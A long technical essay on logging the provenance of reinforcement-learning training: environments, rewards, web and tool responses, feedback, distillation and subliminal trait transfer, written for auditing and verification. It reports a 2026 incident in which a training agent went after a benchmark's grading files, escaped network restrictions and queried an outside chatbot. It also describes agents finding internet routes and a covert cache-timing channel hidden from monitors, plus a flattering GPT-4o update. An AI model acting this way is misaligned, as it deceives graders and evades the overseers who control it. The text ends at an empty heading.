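Two founders of environment companies say exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Developers who pay the lower price may therefore train on the same tasks as their competitors. If a supplier's grading program accepts a wrong answer, several developers' models could learn the same bad habit. One developer's records would not reveal the connection unless they named the supplier.

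Developers also have a reason to hide this information, because a list of environments shows which skills a company is trying to improve. Interviewees mentioned confidentiality as one reason for building environments in-house. To keep the list confidential, a developer could give a verifier the hashes during training and disclose the suppliers' names only under the kind of restricted inspection that Shavit proposes.

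Suppliers of reinforcement-learning environments often do not know how developers use them. A developer may run reinforcement learning in an environment, or collect successful rollouts from it to use as examples for supervised fine-tuning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of simulated websites, at about $20,000 each, to develop its ChatGPT Agent, and that laboratories feed logs from earlier runs into the training of later models. If this is right, an environment can influence a model that never ran in it. The later model's corpus log would list some text files, which could be traced to the simulated website only if their origin was recorded.

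Tasks that a developer builds itself can also have several sources. For some of its office-work tasks, Reflection took a real document from the web, had one model write instructions and marking criteria around it, and had models from another family vote on whether the result was sound. About 42% of the tasks passed. The record of such a task should include the web document, the writing model and the voting models, even though the developer would describe the task as its own.

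### How much information a reward can carry

A pass-or-fail score holds at most one bit. Sheng and colleagues' mathematics run had 1,000 steps with 4,096 scores each, so its scores hold at most 4.1 million bits, or about 0.5 megabytes, compared with about 33 gigabytes for the text of the rollouts.

A score reaches the full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. For a task that the policy passes with probability p, the information per score is

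H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, 0.81 bits when a quarter succeed, 0.14 bits when one in fifty succeeds, and zero when every attempt has the same outcome.

If the run were repeated with the same starting weights, problems, settings and random draws, and only the scores changed, each different sequence of scores could lead to a different final model. There are therefore at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible final models. This bound doesn't limit how different those models are from one another, and changing a single bit of the scores can make the difference between a careful assistant and a dangerous one.

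Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Ord estimates that each token of text gives a model at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning task that takes more than 10,000 tokens gives less than one bit for the whole attempt, and a long software task may take more than a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of computing.

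Applying Ord's figures to Reflection's model gives a similar contrast. At 3 bits per token, its 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens would contain about 9 terabytes of information. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts, and 100 million pass-or-fail scores hold at most 12.5 megabytes. These are rough ceilings, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less.

Partial credit raises the limit on how much information a reward can carry. A score stored as a 32-bit number could hold 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Developers sometimes discard the extra detail, as Reflection did when it graded office work against many criteria and then converted the total to a 1 or a 0. Reflection also used a length penalty that could take many values, but anyone with the rollout can calculate its length, so the penalty adds no outside information beyond the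 rule itself.

A few well-chosen bits can still improve a model a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of a model and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. The paper also cites an earlier result of 88.2% for the same untrained model, so the real gain on this test may be much smaller. The results across six mathematics tests are more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% in earlier work that trained all the weights.

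Those 26 bytes are useless without the frozen weights, because they only adjust how strongly the model uses directions it already has. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a related finding that, in reinforcement learning, training a small set of added weights works as well as training every weight. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which its author calls speculative. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with the task, while every reward concerns the task. Rewards can therefore quickly improve a model that can nearly do the task already, but they are far too sparse to teach a model language from scratch. If this is correct, much of the ability that the environment brings out during reinforcement learning comes from the starting weights.

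The bound also leaves out all the text the policy reads, which in the calendar example includes the bug report, the library's code and the response to each command. If the policy repeats a fact from one of those responses in its reasoning and then passes the hidden tests, the update makes the whole answer more likely, including that fact. The weights can therefore absorb information that was never in the score. The hidden tests affect the weights only through the scores, unless the policy finds a way to read them.

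Even after a very large run, developers don't need to discard the scores to save storage. But a verifier could learn little from the scores alone, because a list of ones and zeros doesn't show what the developer rewarded.

### A change of objective with the same data

In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported an experiment with software that designs new molecules and scores them using predictions. The software normally rewarded molecules predicted to act against a disease and penalised those predicted to be toxic. When the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead, the software proposed large numbers of molecules that it rated as highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the predictions remained untested.

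The generator had learned from mostly drug-like molecules, and the company had built its toxicity predictor to keep harmful drugs out of development, so the hazard did not come from a new collection of dangerous documents. A data log covering both would have listed the same kind of material for the safe version and the dangerous one. The toxicity data did make the experiment possible, but removing it would also have taken away the company's means of avoiding toxic drugs.

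Information counts would not have exposed the difference either, because reversing a penalty takes one bit and the scores could take up the same space before and after the change. A hash of the scoring function would have shown that it had changed, but a verifier would have had to read the code to learn that a penalty had become a reward. Reading it is easy when the scoring function is a short formula and much harder when it includes a judge model with its own weights.

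### A custody entry for an environment

| Field | What the developer records | What a verifier could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The digest of the container image or simulator, and of any model inside it | Leftover files that give away the answer |
| Seeds | Every seed for a generator or simulator, and every random choice at the start of a rollout | Which of the possible tasks the policy met |
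| Task list | The hash and origin of each task, with the training steps at which the developer added or removed it | Tasks that the developer dropped after the policy had already trained on them |
| Reward-function version | The tests, judge model, marking criteria, time limits, thresholds and penalties, with the training steps at which each applied | A change of objective with no change of data |
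| Supplier | Who built each task, from what material, and whether other developers could buy it | A flaw that several models share |

The entry should include the training steps because environments change during a run. Reflection changed its mixture of tasks five times. For about a quarter of the run, it used only mathematics, science and programming contests, then switched to software engineering alone. It added harder software tasks 83% of the way through. A single entry written at the end would describe only the last mixture, so the developer has to add a new line at each change and keep the old ones.

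The developer also has to keep the images and grading programs themselves, because a verifier may need to run them. These files take up far more space than the entry.

Liu Hung Ming built a small working version of such a record. It ties each decision to the environment version and the random seeds, and it links entries by hashes so that later changes are visible. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator reproduced the recorded results. Liu notes that this check cannot establish whether the person keeping the record was honest, since a developer could run a second environment and never record it. A supplier could reduce part of that risk by signing the digest and the grading program it delivered. The signature would confirm what the developer received, but not how many rollouts the developer ran or whether the developer later changed the grading program.

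## Web pages and tool responses met during training

A tool response is any text that a search engine, web page, code runner or other program returns to the policy. In search tasks, the policy's queries determine which outside text it receives. A developer can hash the search tool's code, but the pages the tool returns may sit on servers the developer does not control.

### One search task from query to update

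Suppose a training task asks in which year a small town's railway station opened, and the reference answer is 1871.

1. Query. The policy writes some reasoning and a search query containing the town's name.
2. Response. The search tool returns three passages. The training software adds them to the policy's context, the text that the model reads before it writes its next token.
3. Answer. The policy writes that a local history page dates the opening to 1871, and gives that year as its answer.
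4. Score. A checking program compares the answer with the reference and gives it a 1.
5. Update. The software works out a change to the weights from the rollout, its score and the scores of the other attempts at the same question.

Suppose the question has 40 tokens, the passages have 1,200, and the policy's reasoning, query and answer have 260. Only those 260 tokens are the policy's output. Software that treated everything after the question as the policy's output would take 82% of its training text from the web.

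### Loss masking

Developers of search agents often avoid this with loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. *Search-R1* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for training models to use a search engine, masks every token the search tool returned and trains only on tokens the policy wrote.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports this choice. Write aₖ for the text that the policy writes at its k-th turn, oₖ for the tool's response, and hₖ for everything in the context before that turn. The probability of the whole rollout τ is

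P(τ) = ∏ₖ π_θ(aₖ | hₖ) · S(oₖ | aₖ)

where S is the probability that the search tool returns that response to that query. The update needs the gradient of log P(τ) with respect to the weights θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms with S have a gradient of zero, because changing the model's weights does not change the search engine. This leaves

∇ log P(τ) = Σₖ ∇ log π_θ(aₖ | hₖ)

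The mask therefore implements the formula correctly. Without it, software adds terms that do not belong in the formula. A correct answer would then make the model more likely to write the passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to write them, even if the passages were accurate and the model had misread them.

Experiments support the algebra, though the measured gain is modest. In *Search-R1*, two models with 3 and 7 billion weights trained more steadily and scored better with the mask. *ZeroSearch* (2025) ran the same comparison on another model with 3 billion weights, using seven sets of questions. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. Five of the seven scores were 1.8 to 2.8 points lower without the mask, and the other two did not change.

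The training record has to include the mask, because the same settings produced different models with and without it. Training on an unmasked page is much like training on a pretraining document with a score attached.

### How a masked page still reaches the weights

The mask removes the page as a target, but the page stays in hₖ, and the probability of every later token depends on it. In the station example, the update makes the policy more likely to write "1871" after reading the question and the passages. Two different changes to the weights would achieve this, and the update rule doesn't distinguish between them. The model could become better at finding a date in a passage and copying it, which would help with many questions. It could also strengthen its association between this town and 1871, which would help it answer without searching.

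One reason to expect copying to matter more is that a passage in view makes the answer easy to predict, which leaves less to learn about the fact itself. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. An update raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability before the update. With the passage in view, the model might give "1871" a probability of 0.95, so the push is 0.05. Without the passage, it might start at 0.02 and get a push of 0.98, about twenty times as large.

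Some developers deliberately train on what the policy takes from a page. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but has the policy write out the evidence it found in them, and includes that evidence in the loss. It does this because, according to the paper, too few facts would otherwise reach the model's reasoning. A sentence from a website can therefore become a training target once the policy has restated it. If the policy copies the sentence word for word, masking the original has no effect on the copy, and a log of the unmasked text would record the website's words as the policy's.

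A page can affect how the model learns from rollouts that never retrieved it. When a misleading page causes one rollout to fail, that failure lowers the baseline for the whole group.

### Live, cached and simulated access

With live access, the tool sends the policy's query to a real search engine or website during training. With cached access, it searches web pages collected and stored beforehand. With simulated access, a program, often another language model, writes the response.

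| Access | What the developer can log | What a verifier can replay | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Each query, the exact text returned, its address and the time | The update, using the saved text. The search may give other results later | Why the search engine chose those pages, and what it would have returned for other queries |
| Cached | Hashes of the stored pages and of the search software, with each query and response | The update and the search | Who wrote a page, and whether anyone planted it |
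| Simulated | The simulator's weights, settings and seeds, with each query and response | The update and, apart from hardware noise, the search | Where the simulator learned what it wrote |

*DeepResearcher* (2025) trained its agent directly on live search engines. The paper lists network delays and websites that block automated visitors among the difficulties, and treats the web's variability as something the agent should learn to handle. Because of that variability, the developer's saved text is the only reliable evidence of what the agent read. The record should include failed requests too, because the agent reads the error message and may choose its next query accordingly.

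Saving the text takes little storage. *ZeroSearch* reports about 64,000 queries in a training run of roughly 12 hours. Assuming 2,000 tokens per response and 4 bytes per token, the whole set would take up about 512 megabytes. At that size, keeping only digests, as Verma's log format does, saves little space.

*ZeroSearch* replaced the search engine with a language model that writes the documents. It reports that 64,000 queries cost $586.70 through Google, compared with $17.70 using a simulator with 3 billion weights and $35.40 using one with 7 billion. But a simulated page can contain a claim that no website ever published, so the developer could record only the simulator as its source.

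Using cached web pages during training can reduce costs and make it easier to keep a copy of what the model read. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) used a snapshot of ClueWeb22, a research collection of web pages, and describes the result as reproducible. It switched to live search only after training, to test whether the agent's skills carried over. Its tool returned cleaned passages instead of full pages. The paper also removed a step from the design it adapted, in which a second model extracted information from each page. In a system that keeps this step, the policy reads the extract, so a copy of the original page would not show what was in the context.

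A snapshot is also a static corpus, so a verifier can search all of it, including pages that the policy never opened. The pages the policy opened still depend on its weights, so the verifier also needs the rollouts.

Developers may still prefer the live web because they expect it to produce better agents. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared several agents with 7 billion weights and reports that those trained on static or simulated web data consistently scored lower than those trained on the live web. But the agents also differed in other ways. DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps and the paper's own agent for 320, while another live-trained agent, WebSailor, learned from carefully constructed questions. The comparison gives developers some reason to want live access, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

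### Detecting documents from the model's behaviour

If text that a model only reads can leave traces in its weights, an outsider might be able to detect them without seeing any log. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested this idea at Google in *Behavioral Canaries*, focusing on documents that customers upload to AI services. Major providers say they do not train on these documents by default, particularly for business customers, but customers have no technical way to check.

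Their auditor can upload documents, ask questions and rate the answers, but cannot see the weights or the training data. The auditor plants a canary, a harmless signal that should show up later if the developer has used the material. Each canary has three parts:

- a rare marker in the document;
- an instruction in the query that links the marker to a quirk of style;
- the quirk itself near the start of the answer, such as a short run of emojis, repeated punctuation or an invented signature in capital letters.

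The auditor's ratings then slightly favour the quirk, but only when the marker is present. The model may learn this connection if the developer trains on the documents along with the questions, answers and ratings, but not if the developer leaves out the documents, as promised, because they contain the marker.

Chen and colleagues used two datasets, one of questions about documents and one of meeting summaries. For each dataset they trained 100 separate policies, 50 with the documents and 50 without, and marked 1% of the interactions. They then gave each policy documents that had played no part in training and calculated

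s = average of [ log p(m | d*, q, y) − log p(m | d, q, y) ]

Here m is the quirk, d is a document, d* is the same document with the marker added, q is the query and y is the beginning of the answer. A positive s means the marker makes the quirk more likely. s was typically about 0.08 on the question dataset, which corresponds to an 8% increase in probability, and about 0.12 on the meeting dataset.

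An effect this small can't be seen in a single answer, but it adds up over many. On the question dataset, the test reached an AUROC of 0.756, the probability that a randomly chosen policy trained with the documents gets a higher s than one trained without them (0.5 is chance). With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of compliant policies, the test detected 67% of violating ones, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 77%. On the meeting dataset, it detected 60%.

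The share of correct accusations depends on how common violations are. Half the policies in the experiment were violators, and 87% of accusations on the question dataset were correct. If only one developer in ten broke its promise, about 43% of the same test's accusations would be correct. A positive result would justify a closer look at a developer's records but would be weak grounds for a penalty.

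The reward model, the network that learned from the auditor's ratings, developed a strong preference for the quirk, with a score of 0.48 on the question dataset. Only about 17% of this preference reached the policy on that dataset, and about 23% on the meeting dataset. The signal vanished when the marked share fell below 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues think a determined auditor could reach 1%, because collections of feedback are small. They cite sizes of about 31,000 and 144,000 interactions, so 1% would be roughly 300 to 1,400 marked interactions. This assumes the developer's filters do not remove the marked interactions. The test also relies on seeing the probability of each token, which some services provide but could withdraw. The models had at most about 2 billion weights, and they call the work a feasibility study.

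A website owner could not use the method as it stands to find out whether a model had trained on a page. The owner could put a marker on the page, but the model learns the quirk from ratings of its answers, and the owner would not be giving those ratings.

### Whether reinforcement learning stores text

Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes a model's style and does little to make it retain specific facts. As a comparison, they put random strings of tokens in the documents and checked whether training had made those strings more probable. The AUROC was 0.54, close to chance.

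Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models readily reproduce data from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their method depends on the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's words from the model's, which developers introduce only after pretraining. When a model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it tends to invent a user's question and answer it, and the result often resembles an example from its post-training data.

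Barbero and colleagues drew a million samples in this way from a 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes the training data. They compared the samples with the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One sample repeated a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training set with the same correct answer and some different wrong options. Its embedding similarity to the original was 0.986, above the team's threshold of 0.95 for counting a sample as memorized, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The team estimates that character matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the data that could be extracted.

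Part of the apparent conflict comes from combining two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answer is the target, and Chen and colleagues accept that this can produce memorization. The dispute is about reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues studied it in another open model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and report recovering both the questions and the accompanying reasoning. Recovering the reasoning is less surprising than recovering the questions, because the update trains the policy on its own rewarded text, so the trained policy should write similar text again.

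The recovered questions are more relevant to web pages. In a typical run, the policy reads the question but is not trained to predict it, as with a masked page. If a model can reproduce such questions, it might also reproduce passages from pages it read during training. But mathematics problems circulate widely online, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining. Neither team tested pages that a policy had retrieved.

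The two experiments also use different standards. A random string has no paraphrase, so a model either gives it a higher probability or does not. A model can reproduce a question with its numbers or options changed, and embeddings can still match it to the original. Jamie Hayes and Ilia Shumailov worked on both the extraction paper and the 2025 study that Chen and colleagues cite for the view that reinforcement learning does not produce explicit memorization, so the disagreement probably reflects different measurements more than opposing camps. A verifier's failure to recover a page word for word does not show that the page had no effect.

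The extraction method works on models whose weights anyone can download, because their users control the template. Closed services normally add the template themselves.

### The September 2026 chatbot incident

A training run at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much the sources a policy reads can differ from its approved list. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the company's account. On September 20, an agent doing a search task had to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using biographical details as clues. It was allowed to read web pages only from an offline copy.

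The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of the ability to find obscure facts online. It found the test's questions and grading script in the stored copy and searched them for the answer, but did not find it. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. After the chatbot correctly answered a simple trial question, the agent sent it 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

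OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

A list of approved sources for this task would have had one entry, the stored copy of the web. OpenAI's detailed account must have come from a record of the agent's actions, which included the failed searches, the questions to the chatbot and the reply. The record also included the agent's use of the BrowseComp files, which the approved list technically covered. Anyone judging the model's later score on BrowseComp would want to know about that use. The record could not show which weights or training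 data produced the chatbot's reply, because another organization ran the chatbot.

OpenAI says that its reward signal had already penalised the behaviour, but a penalised rollout still changes the weights if it enters a batch. The change depends on the text in the policy's context, which here included the chatbot's reply. To find out whether the outside text had any effect, a verifier would need to know whether the rollout entered a batch and which updates followed before staff stopped the run. This matters less in practice in this case because OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

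Finding such events in the records can take a long time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working through petabytes of agent activity logs in a wider review of internet use during training and evaluation, and that it had not moved as fast as it would have liked.

OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident. Training of its other frontier models resumed on October 1, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). In the statement, OpenAI says it has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training and built what it calls an offline world from cached pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that simulated internet environments supplement the cache, and that Anthropic has also begun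 to restrict internet access for its newest models.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. The company plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", a position it maintained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI moved training offline for security, but the change also gives a verifier a stored collection to inspect instead of a web that keeps changing.

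Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections in its offline system for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the system, they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions. Capturing all traffic at the network edge would help reveal such routes.

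The attacking agents also found a way to pass messages to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. These messages could stay inside one machine and never cross the network edge. A rollout log would probably contain the timing program's output, but a reader might see only a column of numbers, with no sign that they carried a message from another agent.

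## Human feedback, AI feedback and teacher models

People can read saved rollouts and web pages later, but feedback on them is often only a number. That number enters training through the loss function, where it determines how strongly an answer moves the weights and in which direction.

### Preference labels and reward models

Much of today's feedback training descends from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them several answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers from best to worst. It then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

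P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, it predicts about a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the rankings. The model can then supply rewards for answers that no person has seen.

The rankings depend on the raters' instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the final evaluations. A reader could not infer this difference from the rankings alone. The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so another group's rankings would have produced a somewhat different reward model.

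The form of the label also affects how the reward model is trained. In their simulated audit, Chen and colleagues used a rule instead of human raters to accept or reject each answer individually, and trained the reward model to predict those labels. A developer's record therefore has to include the reward model's loss function as well as the labels.

### Judges that apply written principles

Also in 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human labels with a model's judgments. The model being trained first criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests, guided by a short list of principles, and learns from the rewrites. It then writes pairs of new answers. A judge model reads each pair with one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and the probabilities it assigns to each answer being the better one become the label.

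A person could read all 16 principles in a few minutes, but the principles alone do not determine the labels. Recomputing a label would also require the judge's weights, which determine how it interprets the principles, and the random draw that assigned a principle to that pair.

Many developers now leave out the reward model and use a judge's score directly as the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) says that much of post-training relies on language-model judges and GRPO. A rubric grader is a judge that works through a list of criteria. For a legal memo, the criteria might include naming the controlling case and giving the correct filing deadline. If a memo meets only one of these two and the developer saves only the total score, the record won't show which one the training rewarded.

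### How a reward for style spread goblins

A reward can also contain a preference that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it rose further in later models. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the word appeared in them at about 78 times the rate in other responses.

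OpenAI found the cause by comparing each reward signal's scores for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its scores for answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI could make this comparison because it had the text of the rollouts, their tasks and a separate score from each signal, whereas a log of total rewards might have hidden the pattern.

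OpenAI's reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew what caused the habit. It describes a loop in which training rewards a style, the style becomes common in rollouts, and developers reuse the rollouts as fine-tuning examples. A corpus log for GPT-5.5 could have listed all of these examples without recording their connection to the reward.

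### Feedback from people using a product

Some developers use their customers' behaviour as the reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described such a system in September 2025. Its model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. As an illustration, Cursor gave a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

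0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to suggest nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor said it needed one and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint to users and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In this arrangement the training environment consists of customers, so nobody can rerun it. A saved record would also contain the customers' private code, which the developer may have promised to delete.

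Users also reward things that developers do not want. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To detect this from a record, a verifier would need both the ratings and each signal's weight in the total reward.

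### On-policy distillation

A teacher model gives far more detailed feedback than a rating. In on-policy distillation, the student, which is the model in training, writes an answer. The teacher reads the same text and computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. The update then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The loss is

L(θ) = E[ average over t of KL( π_S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ], with y drawn from π_S

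where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, x the prompt and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer that comes before position t. This is the reverse KL divergence, because the student's distribution comes first. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains the consequence: the loss penalises a student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely, but not for dropping some of the options that the teacher would have considered.

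Suppose only three tokens could come next.

| Token | Student's probability p | Teacher's probability q | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.36 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.95 | −0.19 |

The last column adds up to 0.6 · ln 7, or about 1.17 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm). To reduce this number, the update changes the raw score behind each token's probability by

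−η · p · [ ln(p/q) − KL ]

A step of size η = 1 on the raw scores lowers A's score by 0.54 and raises B's by 0.23 and C's by 0.31. The student's probabilities for A, B and C become about 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17. Further steps would bring them closer to the teacher's.

The student would write A at this position seven times out of ten, and the log would then contain A. Supervised fine-tuning on that text would make A more likely, whereas distillation on the same text makes A less likely and C more likely, even though the student wrote the whole log and C does not appear in it.

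### What the developer computes and what it could save

According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), the most common version uses only the token that the student wrote, with a reward of ln q − ln p, instead of calculating the full sum. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes this reward as a measure of how much the teacher prefers the student's choice. In the example, the reward is −1.95 if the student writes A, 0 for B and +1.95 for C. The average over the student's choices is −1.17, the negative of the divergence.

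A single sample provides less information than the full sum. When the student writes A, the update uses the teacher's low score for A but not its scores for B and C. It lowers A's raw score and raises the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so B rises by 0.39 and C by only 0.19. The updates favor C on average over many samples, some of which contain C.

A compromise is to keep only the top K tokens at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) includes a version that uses the teacher's most likely tokens. The choice affects what the student can learn. With K = 2 in the example, the student's list would be A and B, which omits the teacher's most likely token, C. The teacher's list would be C and B. A record that stated only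 "top-K distillation, K = 2" would not show which list was used.

A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information about a whole answer. For a 2,000-token answer, sampled-token distillation gives 2,000 numbers, one per token. Full distillation gives one for every vocabulary entry at each token, which comes to about 100 million with the 50,304-token vocabulary of Tang and colleagues' models.

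For a run as long as Sheng and colleagues' mathematics run, the sampled-token rewards would take about 33 gigabytes, as much as the text. Saving 16 tokens and their probabilities at every position would take about a terabyte, and saving probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take about 1.6 petabytes. At that size, it is more practical to keep the teacher's weights and recompute the probabilities when needed.

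The record needs to show which teacher scored which text, because a student may have several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which a routing function sends each question to a specialist teacher for its subject. Teachers may also see different amounts of the answer. In the standard method, the teacher reads the student's reasoning and what follows it, whereas *Muted Distillation* hides the reasoning from the teacher. The same teacher would therefore give the same student text different probabilities under the two methods.

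### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A natural response is to filter the training text for anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment with the freely available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

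1. They gave a teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those examples, without the instruction about cats.
4. They put 50 questions about preferences, such as "What is your favorite animal?", to the student 100 times each.

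The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student named it in up to 50.4%.

The effect was fragile. The 50.4% came from a student trained and tested with the same standard introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Without the introduction at test time, the figure fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, and varied the size of the set. The effect was weak for very small and very large sets and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. They concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA.

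Later work contradicts that conclusion. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a direct reply, reports the effect for every size of the added set and for training all the weights, if the learning rate and the amount of data are right. Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights of a small model. Nief and colleagues' finding about the introduction is harder to dismiss. It means that a verifier who tests the student under one system prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

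In Cloud and colleagues' theory, the effect arises because teacher and student share starting weights, so imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student in a similar direction to the one the teacher took. They found no transfer when they tested independently initialized models. Tang and colleagues examined this condition more closely using 160-million-weight models from the Pythia family, whose developers released versions that differ only in starting weights or in the order of pretraining data. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

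| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is therefore absent or tiny for most pairs without shared starting weights, but it is more than chance would produce. One student with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text transferred positive sentiment toward subjects such as the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan between model families. Shared starting weights make transfer much more likely but are not necessary.

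Part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training examples with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher used it. A person checking the new lists one by one would see only random numbers, but training on them preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in another family.

A student may also change in ways that questions about its favourites do not detect. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the thing in question, though those students rarely named it as a favourite.

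On-policy distillation produces the effect with even less obvious material, because the student writes the text. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of ordinary text, removed any that mentioned the target animal or related words, and trained the students to match a biased teacher's probabilities on the rest. The teacher's preference for the animal still transferred. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave. When they removed 43 tokens for animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not vanish if teacher and student were the same model.

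### A trait carried by scores alone

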